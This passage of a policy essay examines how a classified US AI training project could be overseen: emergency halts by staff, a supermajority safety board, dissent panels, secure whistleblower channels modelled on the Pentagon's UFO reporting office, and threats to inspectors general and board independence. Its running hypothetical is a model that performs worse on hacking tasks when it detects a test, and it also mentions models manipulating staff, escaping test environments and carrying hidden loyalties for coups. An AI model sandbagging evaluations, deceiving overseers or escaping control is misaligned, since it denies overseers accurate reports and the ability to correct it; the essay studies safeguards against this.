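Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run if they suspect an extreme and imminent risk. They would contact a designated senior colleague, the only intermediary needed to carry out the halt. That colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had become good at manipulating people.

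A longer halt would need approval from more senior people. The person who requested it might have to justify it to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the case could go to the board and a senior executive branch official a few hours later. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume training. The president could also order a halt, but only through the designated colleague, because the data center would have no outside network connection.

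Other industries already give workers similar powers. At Toyota's factories, any production-line worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the line. Construction and manufacturing firms often let employees stop work they consider dangerous. An AI training run should be easier to restart than most of this work, since engineers routinely save copies of a model during training and can continue from the latest one. But a car worker's supervisor can often see the fault within minutes, whereas it might take days to work out what a model is doing.

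A hostile insider could use false alarms to delay the project. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that a halt of more than an hour would need senior approval. An hour is less than 0.05 percent of a 90-day training run, so one false alarm would cause little delay. Repeated alarms would cause more, but the project could limit them by adopting an NRC rule that bars people from raising the same issue again without significant new information. A saboteur might also prefer a less conspicuous method, such as corrupting the training data, because requesting a halt would draw attention to the person making the request.

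The alternative is to let staff request a pause that the compliance or risk team must consider quickly. This would reduce the danger of sabotage, but it could be too slow if a model became uncontrollable within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts disagree about whether this could happen and concludes that letting all staff halt work immediately is the most cautious policy. A project could reasonably use both rules, allowing an immediate halt for a short list of emergencies, such as a model trying to break out of its test environment, and requiring a quick review for everything else. The engineer's finding would probably belong in the second group, unless officials were about to connect the model to a sensitive network.

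### A board that can say no

The board would have to approve each major step: starting to train a model, moving from initial training to further refinement, letting the project's own staff use it, and giving it access to new systems or data. Before each vote, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Approval would require a supermajority. On a five-member board with a two-thirds threshold, four members would have to agree, so two unconvinced members could block the step.

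This may be the most valuable part of the design for the engineer. In the other routes, someone mostly has to show that there is a problem before anything changes. Here, the project would have to show that the model was safe, so an unclear result would count against continuing. The project would struggle to show safety if its evidence came from tests that the model might be deliberately failing.

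The obvious drawback is that the board might never let the project proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Leaders who fear losing a race with China would find pauses hard to accept. Under the proposed design, other officials would handle strategy, the board would be limited as far as possible to technical safety, and a separate body would assess rivals' progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own project less cautious.

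An internal order could create a dissent panel, but the board would need an act of Congress to have binding authority. The closest precedent in a secret program is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The Energy Department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but doesn't have to accept them. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

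An equivalent requirement for AI would be harder to write. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, so an impressive record in machine learning may not be enough. CAISI and independent research groups such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, could supply some of the board's members.

### Who appoints the panel and the board

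The main objection to an internal process is that project leadership could choose the people who review a dissent. This can happen even in an agency with detailed rules, such as the NRC. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds, 2008), the head of the NRC's reactor office appointed all three members of a panel to review a dissent about how agency staff were closing a safety issue. The panel members may have been fair, but a dissenting engineer on the project would have reason to worry if the project director appointed the whole panel.

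Senate confirmation doesn't fully solve the problem at board level. *How The NRC Lost Its Independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported that President Trump had fired a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, replaced its chair and required White House review of all its draft rules. A president who wanted an AI project to move faster could try to replace reluctant board members in the same way. The supermajority rule wouldn't prevent this, but it would make it harder because the president would need more friendly votes.

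Hastings-Woodhouse partly answers the objection by dividing the work. An audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules, while a separate risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. Congress could put a special inspector general in charge of the audits, so that the audit team would answer to someone other than the project director. Members of that team could then serve on dissent panels. Congress could also require notice before the president removed a board member, as it already does for the intelligence community's inspector general.

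The research group Forethought makes a broader case for dividing authority. Its 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. The danger is greatest if a few leaders have exclusive access to the strongest systems or secretly train a model to be loyal to them. Forethought recommends giving several parties access to the most capable models, auditing those models for hidden loyalties, and strengthening government oversight of the projects that build them.

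For a classified project, this suggests that the auditors and the board should be able to test the model without asking the director. It is also a good reason to let staff report concerns outside the project as well as inside it. If the engineer discovered that the model secretly obeyed the director, a panel inside the director's organization would be a poor place to report it. NRC employees who use the dissent process keep their right to go to the inspector general or Congress, and an AI project should have the same rule.

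### The engineer's dissent

Suppose the engineer's project has adopted this design, changed so that contractors can appeal and the board decides dissents about the director's orders. The model is still in its initial training and isn't connected to outside networks. The engineer decides that the logs don't justify an emergency halt and files a dissent through a surrogate on the audit team.

The engineer suggests two experienced testers for the panel, and one joins. The panel starts work within days because its members are already on the access list. They repeat the hacking tests on a saved copy of the model so training can continue. If the gap disappears, the engineer gets a written explanation and the dispute ends.

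Suppose instead that the gap shrinks but remains on some tasks. On the NRC's new schedule, the board would have the panel's report and decide within two to four weeks. It might let the initial training finish but require better tests before the next stage. When the board votes, the project director argues that the remaining gap is too small to matter. Two of the five members disagree, so the project has to improve its tests before it can continue.

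The result would depend on those two members still serving. If the president had replaced one of them the week before with someone who trusted the director, the project would probably have had its four votes. The engineer would then have to take the panel's report to an inspector general.

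## How classified facts can be reported without leaking

When the engineer takes the panel's report to an inspector general, more people learn that the model is unreliable and what makes it fail. Security officials have good reasons to object to that, and they can do so without judging whether the engineer is right.

### Why security officials resist new recipients

Anyone who can read a secret can leak it, sell it or lose it to a hacker. Security clearances reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Edward Snowden had one when he leaked NSA documents. An office that collected reports from many projects would be an especially attractive target.

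A leaked AI safety report could do more damage than most leaked complaints. The engineer's logs might contain working attacks on software that people still use, and a report about a model's knowledge of pathogens might have to include the method the model suggested. Even a one-sentence summary of the engineer's finding would help an enemy, who could plant signs of a test in its own networks so that the model would hack them less effectively.

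Spies may already be inside the companies that build these models. After a year of work and more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris (2025) concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all the leading US labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Lab insiders had told them earlier that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, so it is hard to check whether the claim holds for every lab. Harris and Harris say most labs have since improved their security somewhat, but a security official still has to plan for the possibility that they are right.

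The four routes expose secrets to different degrees. A panel inside the project would give almost nobody new access, and an inspector general would give access to a few investigators. CAISI would add several evaluators and perhaps a second copy of the weights at another site. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act adds no cleared recipients, though staff might misread its list of recipients as permission to share secrets.

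### What staff do without a lawful route

Supporters of protected channels reply that staff with no lawful route are more likely to leak. An engineer who expects a model to cause a disaster but can't lawfully tell anyone able to prevent it must either keep quiet or break the law. The penalties will keep most people quiet. According to The Debrief, someone who breaches a secrecy agreement can lose their clearance and any royalties from the disclosure, and may face prosecution. These penalties are probably least likely to deter people who believe many lives are at stake.

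Harris and Harris's findings also support this side of the argument. Some of their sources wanted to report poor security and said executives had shut down calls to improve it. One former researcher told them labs were trying to crack down on technical staff suspected of talking to the government. If Chinese spies already know what a lab is doing, keeping an American inspector out mainly prevents the American government from learning about it.

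Suppose 1,000 people are on a project's access list and a new channel adds ten recipients. If the recipients are no likelier to leak than anyone else, the total risk rises by roughly 1 percent, so the channel has to prevent only one in every hundred leaks by project staff to offset this. If foreign intelligence services target the recipients so heavily that each is ten times as risky as a staff member, the channel has to prevent one in ten. This assumes that all leaks do equal harm, which they don't, but it suggests that a small channel needs only a modest effect on staff behavior to be worthwhile.

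A reporting channel may not reduce leaks even modestly if reports to it lead to no action. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, first used a lawful channel, helping with a complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general about a surveillance program, and later talked to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, but their case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

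### Secure ways to send a report

The simplest precaution is to report in tiers. The engineer's first message would contain only a name, a safe way to make contact and a statement that they have a concern about an AI system. It should leave out the employer and the project, because the very existence of some programs is classified. A cleared investigator would then hear an outline of the concern in person, and only the specialists who had to check the finding would see the logs. In the hypothetical case, the inspector general needs to know that the scores differ when there are signs of a test, but doesn't need to see the attacks that the model wrote.

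*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a government coordinator that would apply a similar filter, passing on only the noteworthy reports. It also warns that vague definitions could make companies report too much for fear of liability. In classified work, excessive reporting would waste time and create too many copies of secrets.

Detailed interviews should take place in a secure facility, preferably one that the project doesn't control. If the engineer has to book a room through the project's security office, the director may hear about the meeting before it happens. The investigator could instead use a room at another agency or in Congress.

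The government also has separate networks for secret and top secret material, which are suitable for sending documents and asking follow-up questions. But a special access program may have its own network, whose administrators may be able to see who wrote to whom. A channel for AI staff would need an account that the project's administrators can't open, and a terminal that people have other reasons to use.

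Most people in the engineer's position would want to consult a lawyer first. The lawyer would need a clearance, permission to learn about the program and a secure place to work. The government can refuse any of these, as with the 2025 complaint that the complainant's own lawyer could not read. Federal courts partly solve this problem in criminal cases involving secrets by having security officers arrange clearances for defense lawyers. Congress could fund a small panel of cleared lawyers for AI staff and have an office outside the project choose them. A few more people would know the secrets, but good early advice could prevent an accidental leak.

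The standard government secrecy agreement for cleared staff includes a notice that it doesn't override their existing rights to communicate with Congress, tell an inspector general about wrongdoing or danger, or use other whistleblower protections. Congress made such a notice a general requirement for federal nondisclosure agreements in 2012.

The notice preserves rights that other laws create but doesn't add any, and it doesn't change people's obligations concerning classified information. A one-page supplement listing each lawful recipient's secure phone number and what each may hear would probably be more useful than the legal wording.

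### Company secrets and government secrets

The engineer's logs may reveal the method for training the model. That method could be a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that a company takes reasonable steps to protect. The government might also have classified the method.

The rules on trade secrets are less strict. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a 2016 federal law protects people from civil and criminal liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee at a commercial lab could therefore show a training log to a state investigator, and neither would need a security clearance. If the government had classified the log, the same act could be a crime, because the immunity covers trade secret claims and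 doesn't override the secrecy laws.

The trade secret immunity also covers only reports of suspected violations of law, and the engineer suspects a danger. An intelligence inspector general could lawfully receive the classified facts, but the immunity might not apply to the company's information in the same file. A company would probably struggle to win a trade secret case over such a report, and would look terrible bringing one, but a nervous employee shouldn't have to rely on that. Congress could extend the immunity to confidential reports of serious AI dangers made through a protected channel.

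The law shouldn't grant immunity for every disclosure about advanced models. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies could then obtain a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them. Protecting public disclosure of dangerous abilities might also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them.

### The UFO reporting mechanism

The closest American precedent for a special channel for reporting on secret programs concerns UFOs, which the government now calls "unidentified anomalous phenomena." The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 required the Pentagon to create a secure way for people to report secret government programs on the subject. The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the Pentagon office that investigates sightings, runs the channel. AARO has found no evidence of alien technology, but the channel's legal design would work just as well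 for AI.

The provision, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), gives unusually broad protection to people who use the mechanism. A report doesn't violate any secrecy agreement, the executive order on classified information or the laws against disclosing secrets. It also counts as complying with the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act, which matters because nuclear secrets have their own classification system, as Guthrie (2025) notes. Officials may not retaliate by firing people who report or suspending their clearances.

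Congress also limited how far a secret could spread. Only cleared staff may run the mechanism. They share each report with AARO's analysts and scientists, whatever its classification, unless it probably concerns a special access program that the Pentagon has already clearly reported to Congress. If a report concerns a restricted program that Congress hasn't been told about, the Secretary of Defense must tell the relevant committees and congressional leaders within 72 hours of that finding. A reporting channel for AI concerns could copy this rule almost word for word.

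The Pentagon opposed an earlier House version. The Department of Defense's *Unidentified Aerial Phenomena Reporting Procedures* argued that publicly acknowledging a system for sharing secrets, and publishing instructions for using it, would create unnecessary counterintelligence risks. The department said it could already authorize staff to receive such reports, and the system would take people and money from AARO's other work. It also objected to making the system's staff "widely known" and "easily accessible", since the subject might attract threats. Congress dropped those words but kept the mechanism and the public instructions. This seems a sensible compromise, since people need to know how to find the office but not who works there.

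Current or former government employees, service members and contractors may use the mechanism if they have first-hand knowledge of a relevant program since 1945. Under AARO's *Submit A Report* instructions, they download a form and email it, leaving out classified information and any unclassified information the government hasn't cleared for release. Staff may then invite them to an interview in a secure location, where they can give classified details.

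The law required public instructions by June 21, 2023, but AARO's reporting website did not open until October 31, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2024). From June 2, 2024, to May 30, 2025, 262 people used the site to contact the office. AARO classed 255 of them as out of scope and selected seven for interview requests, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*. It did not say how many of the seven agreed to talk or gave it anything classified. The report was released in July 2026, more than a year after the period ended, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon investigating mysterious UAP event reported by the Navy near Virginia’s coast* (2026).

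These numbers are mildly reassuring about security. The first stage screened out almost everyone before a classified interview, so a public form need not lead to many such interviews. But AARO had to screen people using only their unclassified answers, which would be harder with AI concerns. "The model behaves differently in tests" could describe a trivial bug or the engineer's finding, so someone should call the person who reported it before rejecting the report.

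AARO's interviews have also helped it check a rumor. Interviewees said the Department of Homeland Security had used a secret program called KONA BLUE to hide "non-human biologics". AARO reported that KONA BLUE was a proposal that nobody had approved, and posted the documents. According to Guthrie, the department's deputy secretary had turned it down because the proposal didn't need the extraordinary security of a special access program.

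### Why some witnesses stayed away

David Grusch, the best-known witness, refused to use the channel. A former intelligence officer who also brought a reprisal case, he claimed to know of secret programs to study alien technology. AARO's *All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office Invitations to Interview Mr. David Grusch* (2024) presents the office's account and includes copies of messages. After AARO approached him several times through other people, Grusch agreed to an interview on November 14, 2023, but didn't attend. He wrote that he needed answers to his legal questions first.

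Grusch's main question, a good one, was how he could tell AARO about UFO programs without exposing ordinary secret work. The law let AARO hear about the programs, but he said that many of them shared classified rules with the ordinary work. He also argued that the law might give AARO a need to know without settling procedures with the agencies that owned the information. AARO replied that it could receive relevant information at any classification level. It gave him a memo from the Pentagon's special access office and later one from the equivalent office in ODNI. Grusch asked again for answers to his specific concerns, and AARO concluded that he had no intention of cooperating.

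AARO probably had the better legal argument, because the statute protects a report of "any information" made through the mechanism and in compliance with it. But Grusch would have faced the consequences if AARO was wrong. The engineer would have the same problem if the logs contained the name of an intelligence target or showed how the NSA had obtained some of the training data. The law should state that a report may include other secrets needed to explain the concern, and the owners of those secrets should agree on handling rules before anyone comes forward.

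Personal distrust made things worse. An acquaintance said there was "bad blood" between Grusch and AARO's director, Sean Kirkpatrick, and Grusch reportedly asked how he could know that Kirkpatrick wasn't a target of a criminal investigation. Grusch had better legal advice than most people could get, because his lawyer was a former inspector general of the intelligence community. But when an intermediary tried to put that lawyer in touch with the Pentagon's lawyers, Kirkpatrick wouldn't give out his own contact details, citing harassment and threats. A permanent phone number for the channel's legal office would have avoided much of this.

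Liberation Times' *New Documentation Reveals Significant Flaws In U.S. Government’s UFO Investigation* reported that other witnesses avoided AARO because they shared Grusch's security concerns and distrusted Kirkpatrick and the Pentagon intelligence office above him. The outlet focuses on UFOs and its sources are anonymous. *Catch and Kill*, by a campaigner writing as invisiblefrontiers, accuses AARO of intercepting and burying witnesses' evidence, which nobody has proved. But the essay also usefully proposes giving witnesses written instructions before they speak, stating which secrecy obligations no longer apply, what they may discuss and who may hear it.

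The government has since tried to reassure people with waivers. In July 2026 President Trump told agencies to waive secrecy agreements for people who reported through AARO or a newer project called PURSUE, according to *Long-hidden UFO information at center of Trump push to free former officials* (Phillips, 2026). The Pentagon issued a formal waiver in September, according to *Pentagon offers new ‘targeted legal relief’ for UAP whistleblowers* (Vincent, 2026). The waiver sets aside the civil and administrative penalties in secrecy and special access agreements, but only for disclosures to PURSUE's representatives, whom Pentagon spokespeople did not identify.

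When officials announced the waiver, they acknowledged that people with direct knowledge had worried about legal liability and losing their clearances. The 2022 law had already protected anyone reporting to AARO from both. This suggests that witnesses either hadn't heard of the protection or didn't believe it, and an AI channel could easily have the same problem.

### Britain's proposed commissioner

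In its 2020 report *Protection of Official Data*, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended a single independent commissioner, created by statute, to receive concerns about any official secret. People could lawfully report alleged wrongdoing to the commissioner even if telling anyone else would break the Official Secrets Act 1989. The commissioner would have to act quickly and could compel people to cooperate with an investigation. The Law Commission also recommended a public interest defense for people prosecuted under the 1989 act.

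The commissioner would have solved part of Grusch's problem, because a witness wouldn't have to work out which secrets belonged to which subject. One well-protected office is also easier for security officials to defend than a dozen. But the proposal covered wrongdoing and crime, so an AI version would also have to cover dangers that break no rule.

The government adopted neither recommendation in the National Security Act 2023, which replaced Britain's older espionage laws but left the 1989 act's rules on leaks largely unchanged. In a 2021 consultation, the Home Office had argued that someone holding secrets could rarely judge whether the public interest in disclosure outweighed the risks. This is a serious argument against letting people go to the press and defend themselves later, but a weak one against a commissioner, a cleared official who would make that judgment for them.

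### Measuring the effect on leaks

There doesn't seem to be good public evidence on whether lawful channels raise or lower the number of leaks. Comparing the number of leaks before and after a channel opens wouldn't work well because leaks are too rare. If a group of projects had two known leaks a year and a new channel cut this to one, it would take about 12 years of records from before the channel opened and 12 years from after for the difference to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough test for ruling out luck. The counts may also miss successful spying.

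Leak investigators could get useful evidence sooner by asking why people leaked. If most had first tried an inspector general or a manager, the priority would be to improve existing channels. If most didn't know that a lawful recipient existed, a new channel or clearer instructions might help. If they wanted money or worked for a foreign government, no reporting office would have stopped them. Anonymous surveys could also show what cleared staff say they would do about a danger their managers had dismissed.

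Security officials also need to know whether the channel leaks. They could record who opens each report and put a different harmless false detail in each recipient's copy, so that a leaked version would show whose copy it came from. They could also send staff fake messages that imitate the reporting office, to see how many reply with secrets. AARO could publish whether any classified fact given to it later appeared in the press. If several years of interviews had produced no such case, the security objection to a similar channel for AI would be weaker. However, a foreign intelligence service that had copied the files would have good reason to keep them out of the press.

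## Whether a report can get past the project's leaders

A channel that never leaked would still fail the engineer if the project's leaders could stop a report from leaving the project. A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, took more than eight months to reach eight members of Congress, and her office has denied holding it back.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

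The complainant, whose name and employer are still secret, alleged that Gabbard had restricted access to classified information for political reasons and that her general counsel's office had failed to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday based on a memo from the inspector general's office. In June 2025 Tamara Johnson, then the acting inspector general, found that the allegation about Gabbard did not appear credible. She couldn't assess the one about the general counsel's office. The complainant's lawyers mention only that she couldn't determine credibility.

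Either way, the complainant could go to the intelligence committees only with the Director's security guidance, which didn't come. If Johnson had found the complaint credible on June 4, the committees should have had it by June 11. Instead, the inspector general's office made it available to the Gang of Eight on February 2, 2026, 257 days after the complainant finished filing it.

Estimates of the delay differ. The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, put it at eight months in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained of "six months of negotiation", which leaves out the time before members of Congress got involved. He and his House counterpart, Jim Himes, later wrote in a letter that it was "over nine months", which is too long if the count starts on May 21.

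Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, told Klepper that there had been no delay and that the complaint was baseless. She said its classified details had made the review "substantially more difficult", and that Gabbard had not chosen the inspector general who rejected it. Gabbard's office also blamed the government shutdown of late 2025, which lasted 43 days and so can explain only about a sixth of the wait. According to the letter from Warner and Himes, published by the Office of Senator Warner, Gabbard also said her acting general counsel had never told her that she owed the complainant guidance. If so, the request stalled in the general counsel's office, which was itself the subject of one of the allegations.

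Critics at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns against government secrecy, see something more deliberate. The group says that soon after the complaint arrived, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office to report directly to her. Johnson later lost the job of acting inspector general, and Christopher Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, now runs the office. The group has no evidence that Kirk or Fox slowed the complaint, and Fox delivered it. But a complainant would reasonably worry about an inspector general who used to work for the person the complaint is about.

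The eight members received heavily redacted material. They asked to see the underlying intelligence report, and Gabbard's office replied that it could not provide an unredacted copy because of "the assertion of executive privilege". Executive privilege is the president's right to withhold some communications, mainly advice from close aides, from Congress and the courts. The press reported that the intelligence involved discussions about Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, but Warner and Himes could not confirm this from the material they had. They called the use of privilege for such a report unprecedented and asked who had claimed it.

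Gabbard's last day as Director was June 18, according to Bolt's *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI* (2026). She had already announced her resignation when her planned successor, Bill Pulte, phoned to tell her she was leaving immediately, according to Raw Story's *Trump ally blindsided Tulsi Gabbard with brutal phone call* (2026). Jay Clayton was Director by October, and the power to withhold the guidance passed to him with the office. It isn't publicly clear whether the complainant ever received it.

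The complaint may well have been weak, and the delay doesn't prove that Gabbard did anything wrong. But it matters to the engineer that Johnson couldn't assess the second allegation, because an inspector general without AI experts could well say the same about the test logs.

### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

An earlier complaint, about President Trump's July 2019 phone call with President Zelensky of Ukraine, reached Congress much faster. The complainant filed it on August 12, 2019. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible and sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, on August 26. Maguire held it while he consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers advised that he did not have to forward it. The intelligence committees received it on September 25, 44 days after it was filed.

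The main difference is that Atkinson told Congress that the complaint existed. His September 9 letter to the House Intelligence Committee didn't describe the complaint's contents. The committee's chairman, a Democrat, subpoenaed Maguire four days later, and on September 24 the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release. The complainant in 2025 also had an ally in Congress, Warner, but he was in the minority and couldn't issue a subpoena.

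In April 2026 Gabbard's office published a long attack on how Atkinson had handled the case. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026) says he interviewed only four people, none with first-hand knowledge of the call, and never asked for the call's official record. It also says that the complainant hid earlier contact with Democratic committee staff, and that Atkinson ignored the Justice Department's advice and "weaponized" the process. Gabbard was herself the subject of a complaint at the time, and her office's language is highly partisan.

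Some of the criticism is fair. An inspector general should want to know whether a complainant has already spoken to a committee, and this complainant concealed having done so, then later phoned to admit it. The criticism that the evidence was second-hand is weaker, because at that stage Atkinson only had to decide whether the allegation appeared credible. He explained in August 2019 that he didn't need the record of the call to do that and was unlikely to obtain it in time. When the White House released the record, it confirmed that Trump had asked Zelensky for a "favor", an investigation of Democrats, though people still disagree about whether that was improper.

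An engineer can avoid most of these criticisms by relying on first-hand evidence and disclosing any earlier contact with Congress. The logs are better evidence than a colleague's account of a call. But the dispute has probably made inspectors general more cautious, since they must all know that Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

### Firing the inspector general

Trump gave Congress the required 30 days' notice that he was removing Atkinson, but put him on leave immediately. In 2022 Congress responded to the 2020 firings by requiring the president to give detailed reasons for a removal, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Congress also limited the use of leave. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the president can't put the intelligence community's inspector general on leave during the 30 days before a removal unless the inspector general's presence at work poses one of several kinds of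 threat. One of these is a threat to "legitimate Government interests", which a determined president could probably interpret broadly.

The tighter law did not prevent another round of firings. On January 24, 2025, officials fired the inspectors general of more than a dozen agencies in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Trump had not given Congress notice or reasons. Eight of the inspectors general sued, including the Defense Department's Robert Storch, who would have been the natural person to receive a complaint about a military AI project.

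On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she did not give the inspectors general their jobs back (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). She reasoned that if she reinstated them, Trump could send the notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later, so they had not lost enough to justify such an order. They may still win back pay. In July 2026 the case was moving toward a final round of arguments.

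A president who fires an inspector general without the required 30 days' notice may therefore face no order to undo the firing. If the president does give notice, an inspector general who already has the logs could still use the 21-day urgent concern procedure to get a finding to the committees before leaving.

Who replaces a fired inspector general may matter more than the firing itself. Storch's successor at the Pentagon, Platte Moring, has reportedly asked department officials about the political consequences of continuing an inquiry into military strikes on suspected drug boats. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, who relays those reports, notes that Moring had never been an inspector general before. The reports don't say that anyone ordered him to stop the inquiry.

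### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for a protected term

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has made it much harder for Congress to protect the AI inspector general or the members of a safety board by giving them fixed terms and letting the president fire them only for misconduct. On June 29 the justices ruled 6 to 3 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him". The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on when it set up dozens of independent agencies.

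The ruling doesn't settle what counts as the president's power. The Court said that some offices exercise none of it, and cited a passage in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) about investigating and informing, which Congress can do through its own committees. An AI office that only investigates and reports therefore has an argument for a protected term. A board that can stop a government project has a much weaker one, because it would be overruling the president's own officials. If Congress wants a board with that power, it may have to let the president fire the members at will.

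Congress may still be able to protect lower-ranking officials from being fired. Bednar (2026) argues in *Slaughter's Silence* that the ruling is best read as covering only principal officers, meaning senior officials whom no other officer supervises. An older precedent, which the majority did not mention, lets Congress restrict the firing of lesser officers if it has given a department head the power to appoint them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats the question as open.

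One judge has since sided with the protected employees. Justice Department officials fired a federal prosecutor, Maurene Comey, by email in July 2025, citing the president's constitutional authority. In October 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) ruled her firing unlawful and upheld Congress's limits on removing prosecutors whom the Attorney General appoints, according to *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers* (Wagner, 2026). Other courts don't have to follow this decision, and a higher court could reverse it.

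If the precedent survives, Congress could let a department head with no stake in the project appoint the AI inspector general, and forbid dismissal without good cause. This official would formally be more junior than today's inspectors general, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, but might be harder to fire. The president could still replace the department head with someone more willing to find cause for dismissal.

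Voting rules may work better for a safety board than rules on firing its members. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts. Suppose a five-member board had to approve each stage of training and needed four members present to vote. If the president fired two members, the remaining three could not approve anything, so the project would stall. The voting rule would work only if the law also barred temporary appointees, and it could stall a safe project whenever the Senate was slow to confirm a new member.

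Staff could also report to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress and can investigate what they report. The president can't fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. The office could not run a safety board, because the Supreme Court has held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Intelligence agencies have long resisted the office's audits, so Congress would have to pass a law giving it access to classified AI projects.

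### Stopping an inquiry without firing anyone

Department heads can also stop an inspector general's work directly. Under the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence may prohibit the intelligence community's inspector general from starting or finishing any inquiry if the Director decides this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". The Director must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

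The Defense Secretary's power is broader. Title 5 of the U.S. Code puts the department's inspector general under the Secretary's control for any inquiry that needs access to intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. An inquiry into a classified AI project would almost certainly qualify. The Secretary can stop the inquiry, block a subpoena or keep the inspector general from seeing the information. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress, and the Secretary has another 30 to give reasons, by which time a training run could have finished.

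Other officials, including the CIA's director and the Attorney General, have similar powers. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* lets the Energy Secretary deny the department's inspector general access to restricted nuclear data and intelligence. This would matter if the government trained a model on weapons data at one of its nuclear laboratories.

All these powers have legitimate uses, since an inquiry could expose an agent or disrupt an operation. The notices to Congress also make the powers awkward to abuse, because a Director who halted an inquiry into an AI model would alert the committees to it. Leaders who want less attention can instead delay adding investigators to the access list or answering a request for guidance, and neither delay requires a notice to Congress.

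Executive privilege becomes relevant later, once Congress asks for documents. It should not apply to the engineer's logs, since a record of test results isn't advice to the president. It could apply to a memo advising the president on whether to continue training despite the logs. Courts can decide such disputes, but slowly. When President Obama claimed privilege over documents about a failed gun-tracking operation in 2012, the House sued, and the two sides did not settle until 2019.

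### Who in Congress may hear the secret

Every route out of the executive branch ends with Congress or a court, and only Congress can take up the safety problem itself. But very few members of Congress may be told about a project. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees before it starts a special access program, but for the most sensitive programs, the Defense Secretary can waive the normal reports and tell only the committees' chairs and senior minority members. Intelligence agencies can limit notice of some covert operations to the Gang of Eight.

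The engineer can't get around this by writing to a sympathetic senator. Doing so can be much simpler when the information is unclassified, as in the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026). This is a 12-page letter to the leaders of a Senate subcommittee on behalf of a former FBI analyst, who says that officials ordered investigations of people for protesting and that she suffered reprisals after first raising this inside the FBI. Her lawyers could describe the alleged orders in detail and email the letter. If the engineer's lawyers did the same with the test logs, the engineer and the lawyers could all face prosecution.

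In 1998 the Senate voted almost unanimously for a bill to let intelligence staff go straight to congressional committees. The Clinton administration argued that this would unconstitutionally take away the president's control over secrets, and Congress settled for a procedure that runs through the inspector general and the agency's head. A new attempt would probably meet the same objection. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such a law is constitutional, so Congress could pass one and defend it in court, but the first person to rely on it would be taking a considerable risk.

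### What members can do with it

Members of Congress who do hear the secret may not understand it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Cheney afterwards that he could not evaluate what he had heard, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. Most members would have the same trouble evaluating a briefing on an AI model that hides its abilities.

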